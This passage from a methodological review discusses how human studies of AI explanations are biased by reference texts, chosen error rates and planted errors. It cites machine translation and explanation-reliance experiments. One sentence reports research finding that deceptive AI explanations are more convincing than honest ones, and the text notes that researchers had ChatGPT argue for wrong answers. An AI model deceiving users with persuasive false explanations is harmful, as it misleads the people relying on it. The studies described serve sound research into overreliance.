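Length probably explains part of this. The reference summaries were shorter than every system's, and crowdworkers who didn't see them favoured longer summaries. When compared with the reference, GPT-3's summaries may have lost points for including more, which isn't necessarily a fault.

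### Reference bias in machine translation

Reference bias is the tendency to rate a text by how closely it matches the reference shown, which lowers the scores of correct answers that differ from it. Suppose methods A and B are always correct, but A gives the same reason as the reference 80% of the time and B only 30%. If participants rate a matching reason 6 and a different one 5, A averages 5.8 and B 5.3. This gap of 0.5 is about as large as the 0.48 gap that came from errors, and a researcher can't tell from the ratings alone whether errors or reference bias caused a gap.

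Researchers have tested for this bias directly in machine translation, where people often judge a translation against a human one because they can't read the original. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) used 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations, each with four professional reference translations. They split twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers in related fields, into four groups of five. Every group judged the same machine translations but saw a different set of references. Participants rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

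The groups' averages were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Pairs of raters also agreed slightly less when they had different references (kappa 0.163) than when they had the same one (0.197). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters.

Four groups scored the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you." The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4, the group whose reference was "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0.

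Each rater saw only one set of references, so a group could have a low average because of its references or because it happened to contain strict raters. Strictness doesn't explain the scores for the example sentence, though, because the group that scored it highest had the lowest average overall. But this is a single sentence that the researchers picked as an illustration, and they had also chosen the 100 translations for being much closer to some references than to others. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary sentences.

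### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed these data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found mistakes in the confidence intervals around the kappas. The corrected intervals for raters with the same reference and raters with different references overlap. This removes the original statistical support for the conclusion but doesn't prove that there is no difference.

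They also pointed out that the average scores of individual raters with the same reference could differ by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the four groups. But each group's score is an average of five people, and such averages naturally vary less than individual scores. Within the four groups, the gaps between the highest and lowest individual averages were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters. The average of five raters would then have a standard error of about 0.33/√5 ≈ 0.15. Four such averages would typically span about 0.3 points by chance, less than half of the 0.76 that Fomicheva and Specia observed.

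So the references probably affected the averages, unless the groups differed in some other way, such as in their number of professional translators. This doesn't show that references unfairly favor some translations over others, because a reference that lowers every score equally leaves comparisons between systems unchanged.

For a new test, Ma and colleagues had professional translators correct the 100 translations, plus another 70 from English into Spanish, without seeing a reference. Crowdworkers rated each machine translation against its corrected version and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference. The corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the translation was wrong, so a correct translation shouldn't lose points for its wording. If reference bias were strong, some translations would score well against the corrected version and badly against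 the ordinary reference.

The researchers reported no significant evidence of reference bias. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the corrected-version scores for the same language pairs.

They found two clear exceptions. In one, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both translations accurate. The second case is reference bias in the sense used here, because raters gave an accurate translation a low score for differing from the reference.

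Two such cases in 170 aren't much of a problem for ranking translation systems. But a high correlation can hide a modest bias, particularly when the texts differ widely in quality. If every translation had been good, differences in wording would have accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) cites this study for the claim that poor references make raters more biased and less consistent, but that isn't what the study found. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) correctly lists it as evidence against reference bias.

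### Later evidence from translation

Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, had more data. Bilingual linguists scored nine systems' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks in each of two language pairs. They scored every translation against the original sentence and also against a reference translation. Professional translators separately corrected the translations. The scores against the original matched the amount of correction considerably better than the scores against the reference. The scores against the reference better matched an automatic comparison with that reference. The researchers took this as evidence that reference bias affects people as well as automatic measures.

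We would expect this result if raters were partly scoring similarity to the reference. The comparison somewhat favours the original, because the translators who made the corrections also worked from it. An error in a reference would therefore affect only the scores that used that reference.

Toral looked at a case where reference bias might have changed a conclusion. At a 2019 competition for translation systems, the best German-to-English system did about as well as a human translator. Raters had scored both against a reference, which was a second human translation. The system's wording was much closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9) than the human translator's was (21.9).

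Toral had two professional translators compare the texts without treating any of them as the standard. They preferred the human translation to the machine translation by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with ties making up the rest. They also preferred the human translation to the reference. Toral concluded that reference bias seems to have played a role in the apparent tie.

But a third evaluator, who wasn't a translator, preferred the machine by 66% to 19%, also without a reference. The competition hadn't relied on professional translators either, so its evaluators' lack of expertise might explain the tie even if there was no reference bias.

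These studies suggest that a reference affects ratings of translations, but usually less than differences in quality do. The effect could be larger for explanations, because two good explanations can give different reasons, while two good translations of a sentence should have the same meaning. On the Spanish medical exam, most of the models' reasons were clinically valid but different from the physician's.

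There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that randomly shows or hides a reference beside language models' explanations. In a fairly simple version, experts would write two valid references for each of 60 cases, and every participant would judge 20 cases with one reference, 20 with the other and 20 with none. The researcher would rotate the cases so that each appears equally often in all three conditions. Strict participants would then affect the three conditions equally, which avoids the main weakness of Fomicheva and Specia's design.

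### Anchors and comparisons

A reference can also change how people use the rating scale. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value or piece of information one sees. They randomly assigned 77 crowdworkers to rate chatbots' replies to Reddit conversations with or without an anchor, which was a standard reply shown with its score of 100 for both readability and coherence. Participants could enter any number as a rating.

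| | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, both questions on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| Average rating, one question per screen | 61.25 | 69.02 |

The anchor moved ratings towards 100. With both questions on one screen, it also made raters more consistent. On a measure where 1 is perfect, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. With one question per screen, consistency rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell slightly for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84.

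Greater consistency alone doesn't justify using a reference. It makes ratings more informative if it comes from participants understanding the scale better, but not if it comes from the same number influencing them all. The experiment always presented the standard reply and its score together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowdworkers rate stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5. Some saw only GPT-2's story, while others saw it beside a human-written story with no score attached and rated both. GPT-2's stories received lower ratings when shown beside a human-written one. Three English teachers also rated the GPT-2 stories, without a human story beside them.

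| GPT-2's stories | Crowdworkers, alone | Crowdworkers, beside a human story | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.44 | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.73 |
| Likability | 3.42 | 2.99 | 2.96 |
| Grammar | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.56 |

Seeing a human-written story next to GPT-2's made crowdworkers more critical of GPT-2's. This brought their relevance and likability ratings close to the teachers' ratings, and Karpinska and colleagues recommend showing human texts alongside generated ones. But for coherence, the crowdworkers who saw GPT-2's story alone gave ratings closer to the teachers'. People may rate a weaker text too low when they see it next to a better one.

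These results are compatible, because a score of 100 can pull ratings up, while a clearly better text can make the other look worse. A study of explanations should therefore show the reference without a score. If the reference is much better written than the explanations, it may also lower their clarity ratings, regardless of their correctness.

### Errors and favouritism in the reference

Using a reference as the standard makes most sense if it is better than the texts people compare with it. In translation, this can no longer be assumed. Kim and colleagues examined data from an annual translation competition in which experts marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The 2024 references came 6th and 9th for English to German, 8th for English to Spanish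 and 2nd for Japanese to Chinese.

Across the three years, 19% to 87% of the segments in a reference contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors were minor or stylistic, so the references weren't necessarily misleading this often. But participants who trust a reference with a factual error will mark down explanations that get the fact right. Wrong answer keys cause the same problem for expert labels, so reviewers should check the reference as carefully as the explanations, ideally without knowing which text is the reference.

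Even an accurate reference can favour one side. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a dataset of customer-service texts in which people had marked personal information, such as names and identity numbers. They scored the same work by two annotators against two references, the dataset's official answers and a fresh annotation by experts. The scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

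| | Official reference | Experts' reference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 |

Changing only the reference moved annotator A's score by 4.95 points and annotator B's by 2.00, which erased A's lead. The official reference had been partly copied from A's work, and it used A's version in 98.7% of the disagreements that nobody reviewed.

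This experiment involved neither ratings nor explanations, so its figures don't apply to user studies, but favouritism could arise there in the same way. An expert who needs 50 references might save time by having GPT-4o draft them and then correcting the drafts. If the study compares GPT-4o with another model, GPT-4o's explanations will probably resemble the references in wording, order and choice of reasons. Writing the references from scratch is safer, as is drafting them with a model that isn't in the comparison.

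A reference can also be more definite than the evidence allows. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a translation that makes it Ravi's or keeps the ambiguity will look wrong. Similarly, if data fit two causes of a delay equally well and the reference mentions only one, participants may rate an explanation that admits the uncertainty lower than one that confidently names that cause.

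### Before, beside or after the explanation

Participants who read the reference before the model's explanation know what to look for, but they can no longer judge the explanation as someone who needs it would. Because they see the reference first, its choice of causes may also seem like the natural one.

Participants who can see both texts on the screen at once don't have to remember the reference, and they can probably spot small factual differences more easily. Differences in wording and order also become more obvious, and the instructions can reduce or strengthen this effect. Fomicheva and Specia asked raters how much of the reference's meaning a translation expressed, so a rater who marked down a translation with a different meaning was following the instructions. Researchers studying explanations could instead ask participants whether the explanation is true, and tell them that it may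 be right even if it gives different reasons from the reference.

If participants see the reference only after the explanation, they read the explanation as an ordinary user would. But they may not remember it well enough to compare the two, and a good first impression may persist even after they learn that the explanation contains an error.

The reference can also be a few plain facts, such as "the tow truck doesn't have to wait for the fine", instead of a polished text. These are enough to expose a false claim, and they give participants little style to compare. They are less useful for judging completeness because they don't show what a complete explanation looks like.

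### Several references

With two or three references, participants can see that there is more than one right answer. When Bentivogli and colleagues automatically compared Dutch-to-German translations with one independent reference, the translations appeared to need changes amounting to 66% of their length. The figure fell to 24% against the closest of nine corrected translations, because much of the apparent error was ordinary variation in wording.

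More references aren't always better, though. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that using several references didn't bring BLEU scores closer to human judgments for high-quality translations. Neither result shows how people would use several reference explanations. Participants would have more to read, and experts would have to write explanations that differ in their reasons as well as their wording, because three versions of the same argument would make any other argument look even more unusual.

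### Source material instead of a reference

Researchers can also give participants the material that the explanation is about, such as a medical record, a chart or the log of a business process, so that they don't depend on one expert's account of it. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) avoided reference bias by having raters compare translations with the Chinese original, so the raters had to know both languages.

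To judge explanations, participants need enough domain knowledge to interpret the material, and people who have it need a reference less. Checking a claim against a log of thousands of parking fines also takes much longer than checking it against a paragraph.

Participants may not use reference material even when they have it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* compared ratings from crowdworkers who had the news article with ratings from crowdworkers who saw only the summaries. The systems' average scores from the two groups had a correlation of 0.93. Crowdworkers who were supposed to judge the summaries against the article may have mostly rated how much they liked the summaries.

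People given both the material and a reference may not use both. Ma and colleagues expected crowdworkers to skip the original, or use it inconsistently, if they also had a reference. Some automatic measures have a similar weakness. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, which scores a translation using both the original and a reference. Replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered a good translation's score about ten times as much, on average, as replacing the original did.

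### Rating before and after the reference

A study can have participants rate an explanation, see the reference, and then rate the explanation again. This measures perceived quality both without and with the answer. The change in ratings is more informative when combined with expert labels, as these invented averages illustrate.

| Expert label | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
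| Wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| Correct, same reason as the reference | 5.8 | 5.9 | +0.1 |
| Correct, different reason | 5.8 | 5.3 | −0.5 |

Before seeing the reference, participants rated wrong explanations about as highly as correct ones. After seeing it, they lowered their ratings of the wrong explanations by 1.6 points, but they also lowered their ratings of correct explanations that gave a different reason by half a point. The smaller drop suggests reference bias, unless participants had good grounds for thinking the reference's reason was stronger. The wrong explanations also differed from the reference, so about half a point of their drop may have the same cause, which leaves roughly 1.1 points for the errors themselves. Without the expert labels, a researcher would see only an average drop and couldn't tell how much of it was fair.

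Participants may stay close to their first rating to appear consistent, or change it because they assume the researcher showed them the reference for a reason. After a few references have exposed errors, they may also become suspicious and give later explanations lower first ratings than an ordinary reader would. Collecting every first rating before showing any reference prevents this suspicion from lowering first ratings, but participants have to read each explanation twice.

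A control group that rates everything twice without a reference would show how much ratings change through repetition alone. If the control group's ratings of wrong explanations fell by 0.2 points, the reference would account for 1.4 points of the 1.6-point drop.

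## Fixing or varying correctness by design

Researchers can use expert labels and reference explanations to identify errors a model has already made, or they can decide in advance which explanations will be correct, making correctness an experimental condition. Four designs take the second approach, and each suits a different question.

| Design | What participants read | Question it can answer |
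|---|---|---|
| Only correct explanations | Explanations from each method, all of them correct | Which method do people prefer when nothing is wrong? |
| Crossed | Every type of explanation, with correct and incorrect items | Does the type of explanation have the same effect on right and wrong items? |
| Stepped | Explanations with several levels of error | How much error does it take to change the outcome? |
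| Rewritten | The same content in different styles | Does style matter when the content stays the same? |

All of these designs still need expert review to confirm that each item is correct or incorrect as intended.

### Only correct explanations

In the example of the assertive and cautious methods, the assertive one scored 0.2 points higher because raters missed more of its errors. If the researcher used only correct explanations, both methods would average 6.0, and the researcher could correctly conclude that people like the two styles equally. But the researcher would not learn that the assertive style makes errors harder to notice, which is probably more important.

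A preference among correct explanations may not extend to incorrect ones. For example, Pafla and colleagues' participants rated human-drawn highlights higher only when the AI's answer was right.

This design therefore works best for questions about clarity, length or order, in settings where errors are rare or someone catches them before the reader does. It is a poor way to study trust, because participants who see twenty items without an error have no chance to show whether they would have noticed one.

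### Crossing explanation type with correctness

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* has the fullest crossed design among these studies. Its 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, each with a different question. The researchers randomly assigned questions to combinations so that hard questions wouldn't be concentrated in one condition.

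The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32 from two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the incorrect answer was correct. Using the same wording for both requests kept the true and false explanations similar in structure.

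| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreement with incorrect answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| "Good justification" (1 to 7), correct answers | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| "Good justification" (1 to 7), incorrect answers | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. For right answers, the increase was 11.0 percentage points without sources and 6.5 with them. For wrong answers, it was 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 with them. The 4.6-point increase could be chance on its own, but the average increase for wrong answers is almost three times its standard error if we treat all the responses as independent.

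In the first column, people agreed more often with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones. This comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Most people's own guess was wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match it. The changes in agreement from one column to the next are more informative than the agreement rates themselves.

Readers gave explanations without sources almost the same quality rating whether they argued for a right answer (5.52) or a wrong one (5.51). Readers did value having an explanation, since answers without one scored below 3.

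When sources were present, the gap between right and wrong answers was 0.55 points. This fits the idea that people notice errors more easily when they have something to check against. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The published averages imply that the gap was about 0.95 points when people opened a source and still about 0.4 when they didn't. Perhaps the links for wrong answers looked less relevant even to people who didn't open them.

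Every explanation in this experiment supported the answer it came with, whether that answer was right or wrong. So, as in the study by Pafla and colleagues, we can't tell how much people were reacting to the answer and how much to the explanation.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Researchers can separate correctness from perceived quality by keeping the answer right and changing only the explanation. In an early study by Morrison and colleagues, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), people classified birds with an AI's help. According to a summary by Baer and colleagues, deliberately incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. However, the study did not test text alone, and later researchers list it among studies of visual explanations.

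Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, used written explanations by GPT-4o. Their 160 participants classified photographs of architecture as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first classified six alone. They then classified twelve more with no help, with an AI's answer alone, or with an AI's answer and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Finally, they classified another six alone.

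The AI's answer was always correct. The incorrect explanations described features of a different style, but the researchers avoided claims that participants could refute just by looking at the photograph.

People who read incorrect explanations did worse while they had the AI's help. The AI's advice was always correct, so each of their mistakes meant overriding it. They also did worse afterwards, when they classified buildings alone, and their written descriptions of the styles were less accurate. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. A study that collected only ratings would have missed the lasting harm.

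In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. The simulation gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, with a sound explanation for seven of them and a misleading one for six. In one puzzle, the students had to find the odd word out. The simulation correctly picked "flowers", but its explanation was that the remaining words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

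Students solved fewer puzzles correctly when the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001). Their confidence was not significantly lower (p = 0.086), which the researchers took as evidence that students hadn't realised the explanations were misleading. But with 22 participants, the study could easily have missed a real drop in confidence.

The researchers also suggest that students were satisfied with the misleading explanations and so didn't check the advice. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because the advice was correct and a student who accepted it without checking would have solved the puzzle. The students who made mistakes must not have followed the advice, more plausibly because the misleading explanations made them doubt it.

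The two kinds of explanation also came with different puzzles, so difficulty could have affected the comparison. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one. Showing each puzzle with the sound explanation to half the students and with the misleading one to the other half would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of difficulty. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

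### Varying correctness in steps

Baer and colleagues used four levels of correctness to test how wrong an explanation has to be before it does harm, which comparing only right and wrong explanations doesn't show. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, and their explanations were simulated heatmaps over charts, not text written by a language model.

Each chart showed a line with 200 points. The researchers started with a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added a bump 30 points wide at a random place. The supposed AI put the chart in class A if the bump was a peak and in class B if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly find the added one without help.

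The heatmap was a coloured band marking the part of the line that had supposedly determined the classification. For one group, it covered the bump exactly. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the bump by 85%, 70% or 55%. For a bump of 30 points, these shifts are about 5, 9 and 14 points. Apart from their position, the bands looked the same in every group, which is hard to achieve with text.

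No actual AI was involved. The researchers made up the rule themselves, so they knew the true explanation and could set its correctness exactly.

The 200 participants, about 50 per group, had to predict the class of each chart. They practised on 20 charts and learned the AI's classification after each one. The test was another 20 charts without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
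|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 |

For each comparison between groups, the researchers tested whether accuracy was lower in the group with the less faithful heatmaps. They also tested whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 charts. The second test matters because failing to find a drop doesn't show that there isn't one.

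| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | p, any drop | p, drop smaller than 0.10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −.066 (−.148 to .017) | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −.146 (−.222 to −.070) | < .001 | .886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 100% | −.165 (−.240 to −.090) | < .001 | .956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% with 85% | −.081 (−.142 to −.019) | .006 | .267 | Meaningful reduction |
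| 55% with 70% | −.019 (−.070 to .032) | .232 | .001 | No meaningful difference |

"Meaningful reduction" here means that accuracy fell and that the data don't rule out a fall of 0.10 or more. The estimated fall can be smaller than that, and for 70% against 85% it is 0.081.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation for the flat part is that accuracy at 70% overlap was already within 0.05 of chance, so it had almost no room to fall by another 0.10. This made the last verdict in the table nearly certain, and an easier task might have shown a steady decline.

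The averages also don't show how widely scores varied between participants. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, while many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

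Participants also rated five statements about the explanations. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI works fell from 59% at full correctness to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, which means that many people whose accuracy was near chance still thought they understood. The ratings correlated with accuracy at full correctness (.28 to .43), but most correlations in the other groups were near zero.

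Chance explains part of that pattern. Someone who guesses on 20 charts will score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11. The spread in the two lowest groups was barely larger (.131 and .125), so most of the differences between people in those groups were luck, which no rating could have tracked. The group with 85% overlap is better evidence, because its spread of .179 means that some participants did understand more than others, yet their ratings mostly did not reflect this.

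A stepped design for text would need a way to count errors. Researchers could write explanations with ten claims each and make none, one, two or three of them false. But unlike shifts of a band, false claims aren't interchangeable. A wrong street name does less damage to an explanation of a late parking fine than a wrong cause does, so the false claims at each level would have to be about equally important.

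### Rewriting the style

The fourth design most directly addresses how style affects ratings. The researcher takes explanations of known correctness and changes only how they are written.

Prompting a model for a different tone can also change the content of its explanations. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found about twice as many factual errors in assertive outputs as in cautious ones. The researcher therefore has to check the new texts for correctness, even if experts approved the originals.

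Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on a small scale in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had GPT-4o predict, from descriptions of people, whether students would pass a class and whether adults earned above a certain amount. It explained every prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and only the final instruction in the prompt differed between styles.

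The predictions should have been the same in every style, but they changed for two of the 58 adults and three of the 58 students. For the adults, accuracy was 75.9% with the neutral prompt and 72.4% with each of the two persuasive prompts. The researchers kept only cases with the same prediction in all three styles and chose 52 for each task.

That made the answers equally correct across styles, but not necessarily the explanations, since two explanations can support the same prediction with different claims. The researchers acknowledge that the extremely persuasive texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

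The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation in one of the styles. Their accuracy didn't differ detectably between conditions (p = 0.44). They followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but more persuasive explanations didn't increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. So having an explanation affected agreement more than its tone did, at least for these short texts about uncertain outcomes.

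Having someone rewrite a finished explanation is safer than having a model produce a new one. A reviewer can list the claims in the original and the rewrite and check that none were added, dropped or strengthened.

Strengthening a claim is the hardest change to avoid, because words that express confidence also affect what the claim says. "The choice of towing company probably adds to the delay" may be a fair summary of the data when "The choice of towing company causes the delay" is not. An assertive version of an uncertain claim can be false even if its nouns and numbers are unchanged. A researcher who wants to study confidence should therefore pick claims that the evidence firmly supports, so that the assertive version is true and the cautious one only understates the evidence. Sentence length, word choice and layout are easier to change without affecting the content.

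### Holding quality high instead

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) looks similar to these studies but fixes something else. It tested whether explanations with high quality scores help people make better judgments. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP, a standard technique, calculated how much each input had pushed the forecast up or down. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these numbers into 120 short texts.

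To keep quality high, the researchers reused the settings that had performed best in their earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). They then compared judgments made with and without the texts.

| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, run again | 45.0% | 47.9% |
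| Predicting how a forecast would change with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judging a new forecast after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Noticing that a forecast came from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant, and the last was a clear loss. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the explanations, also made all 2,730 judgments, and language models had given the earlier quality scores too. The study therefore shows that texts some models rate highly didn't detectably help two models with these tasks. The researchers call for tests with people.

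Failing to detect a benefit also doesn't show that there was none. Three of the first four differences were small gains, and the margins of error were wide enough to include useful ones.

The task with corrupted data shows why holding quality constant doesn't guarantee correctness. The researchers changed the records so that past winter use looked low and summer use high, and had the models explain the resulting forecasts. The explanations faithfully described what had driven the forecasts, but the forecasts rested on false data. The judges called 85% of these forecasts reliable when they saw an explanation, compared with 70% when they didn't. Explanations also slightly raised the share of sound forecasts they called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%, so the explanations seem to have made the judges readier to approve forecasts whether or not they were sound.

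Human studies could borrow a method from the repeated first task, where judges in one condition read an explanation that belonged to a different week. The matching and mismatched conditions used the same set of texts, so length, tone and vocabulary were identical across the set. Accuracy was 47.9% with the matching texts and 45.8% with the mismatched ones, and confidence was nearly the same. The swap produces rather crude errors, but it avoids having to write false explanations that resemble the true ones.

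### An artificial error rate

Most of these designs make the AI wrong far more often than it would be in use. Theta was wrong half the time, and half the answers in Palod and colleagues' study of false trust were wrong. An even split gives a more precise estimate of how often people accept wrong answers. If 100 people judge eight items each, a 50% error rate yields 400 judgments of wrong items. A 5% error rate yields only 40, and the standard error of the estimate grows from about 2.5 to 8 percentage points.

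The drawback is that overall results then depend on the accuracy rate the researcher chose for the model. If Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time, the agreement figures from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* would give the following shares of correct final answers.

| Theta's accuracy | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the study | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
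| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

When Theta is right 50% of the time, people do best with sources and no explanation. When it is right 90% of the time, they do best with both. Explanations alone beat sources alone when Theta is right more than about 75% of the time. A company that read only the experiment's averages might remove explanations that help its users on balance.

The remedy is to report results for correct and incorrect items separately, as the researchers did, so that others can weight them by the error rate of the system they care about. This weighting assumes that people treat each item the same way whatever the error rate. Theta's users got no feedback and couldn't easily tell how often it was wrong, but people who use a system for months may learn to trust it more, or less.

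Alternatively, researchers can copy the model's real error rate. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4's advice was right for 16 of the 20 items in each condition, close to its actual accuracy on the task. The researchers also made the first five pieces of advice correct to keep participants from losing confidence in the AI.

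Written reasoning increased the share of wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.004). Professional tutors followed 66% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict alone and 75% when they also saw its reasoning. For other participants, the shares were 76% and 80%. These figures come from four wrong items per person in each condition. With no AI, people gave the same wrong verdicts about half the time, so the tutors' 75% includes mistakes they would have made anyway and is not all overreliance.

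Starting with correct advice makes the order of the items artificial, even if the total number of correct answers is realistic. Cabitza and colleagues put nine correct answers in a row at the start. An error after a run of correct answers may be harder to notice than one in the first few items, so studies with different orders aren't directly comparable.

### Errors unlike those that models make

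Researchers who write errors, or ask a model to write them, choose how easy the errors are to find. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* shows by chance how much this choice matters. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

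| Explanations for wrong answers | Agreement with the answer | "Good justification" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% | 5.13 |

People agreed with the answer 13.6 percentage points less often when the explanation contradicted itself, a larger difference than the one between having an explanation and having none. This result comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, researchers would probably conclude that readers are fairly alert to errors if they planted only contradictions, and that readers are not if they planted only consistent falsehoods.

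The incorrect explanations in the architecture experiment also didn't match the answers they accompanied, since they described a different style. Errors by current models are often harder to notice, as in the explanations of the counter circuit that students read in the study by Thota and colleagues.

Deliberate persuasion can push the bias in the other direction. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the effect stated in its title, and an explanation that a model wrote to defend a falsehood may be more convincing than one that is wrong by mistake. Theta did ask ChatGPT to defend wrong answers, but notes that the results resembled what ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question.

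Collecting errors that models make on their own avoids both problems. Such errors are becoming rarer and tend to occur on hard questions, so the questions behind them will be harder than those behind an ordinary set of correct explanations. Pairing each wrong explanation with a correct one for the same question, from the same model or a similar one, keeps the difficulty equal. If there are too few natural errors, researchers can at least sort them by type and plant errors in the same proportions.

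### Correcting false information afterwards

Researchers who deliberately show people false statements have a duty to correct those statements. Participants in the Theta experiment learned at the end that some responses may have contained inaccurate information. This warning was honest, but it didn't identify the false statements. One false response stated that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. A participant who believed it would not have learned from the warning that echidnas also lay eggs.

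A specific correction would list each false claim with the right answer and a short reason. Theta's users each saw a different selection of wrong answers, so the simplest approach would have been to give everyone the correct answers to all 12 questions.

Even a specific correction may not undo all the effects of a false explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation still affected people after they had been corrected, and their own participants carried the wrong features into the next task. When the subject is medicine or law, researchers could ask a few questions after the correction to check that it worked. They could also choose falsehoods that nobody will act on. The charts in the heatmap experiment suit this purpose well because a wrong belief about an invented classifier has no consequences outside the study.

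Correcting each error immediately is safest for participants but interferes with the experiment. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right. Participants could use this feedback to learn how often the AI was wrong and adjust how much they trusted it on the next item. If a study needs ratings from people who don't know the error rate, researchers have to withhold corrections until after the last rating.

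## Measuring correctness and using it in the analysis

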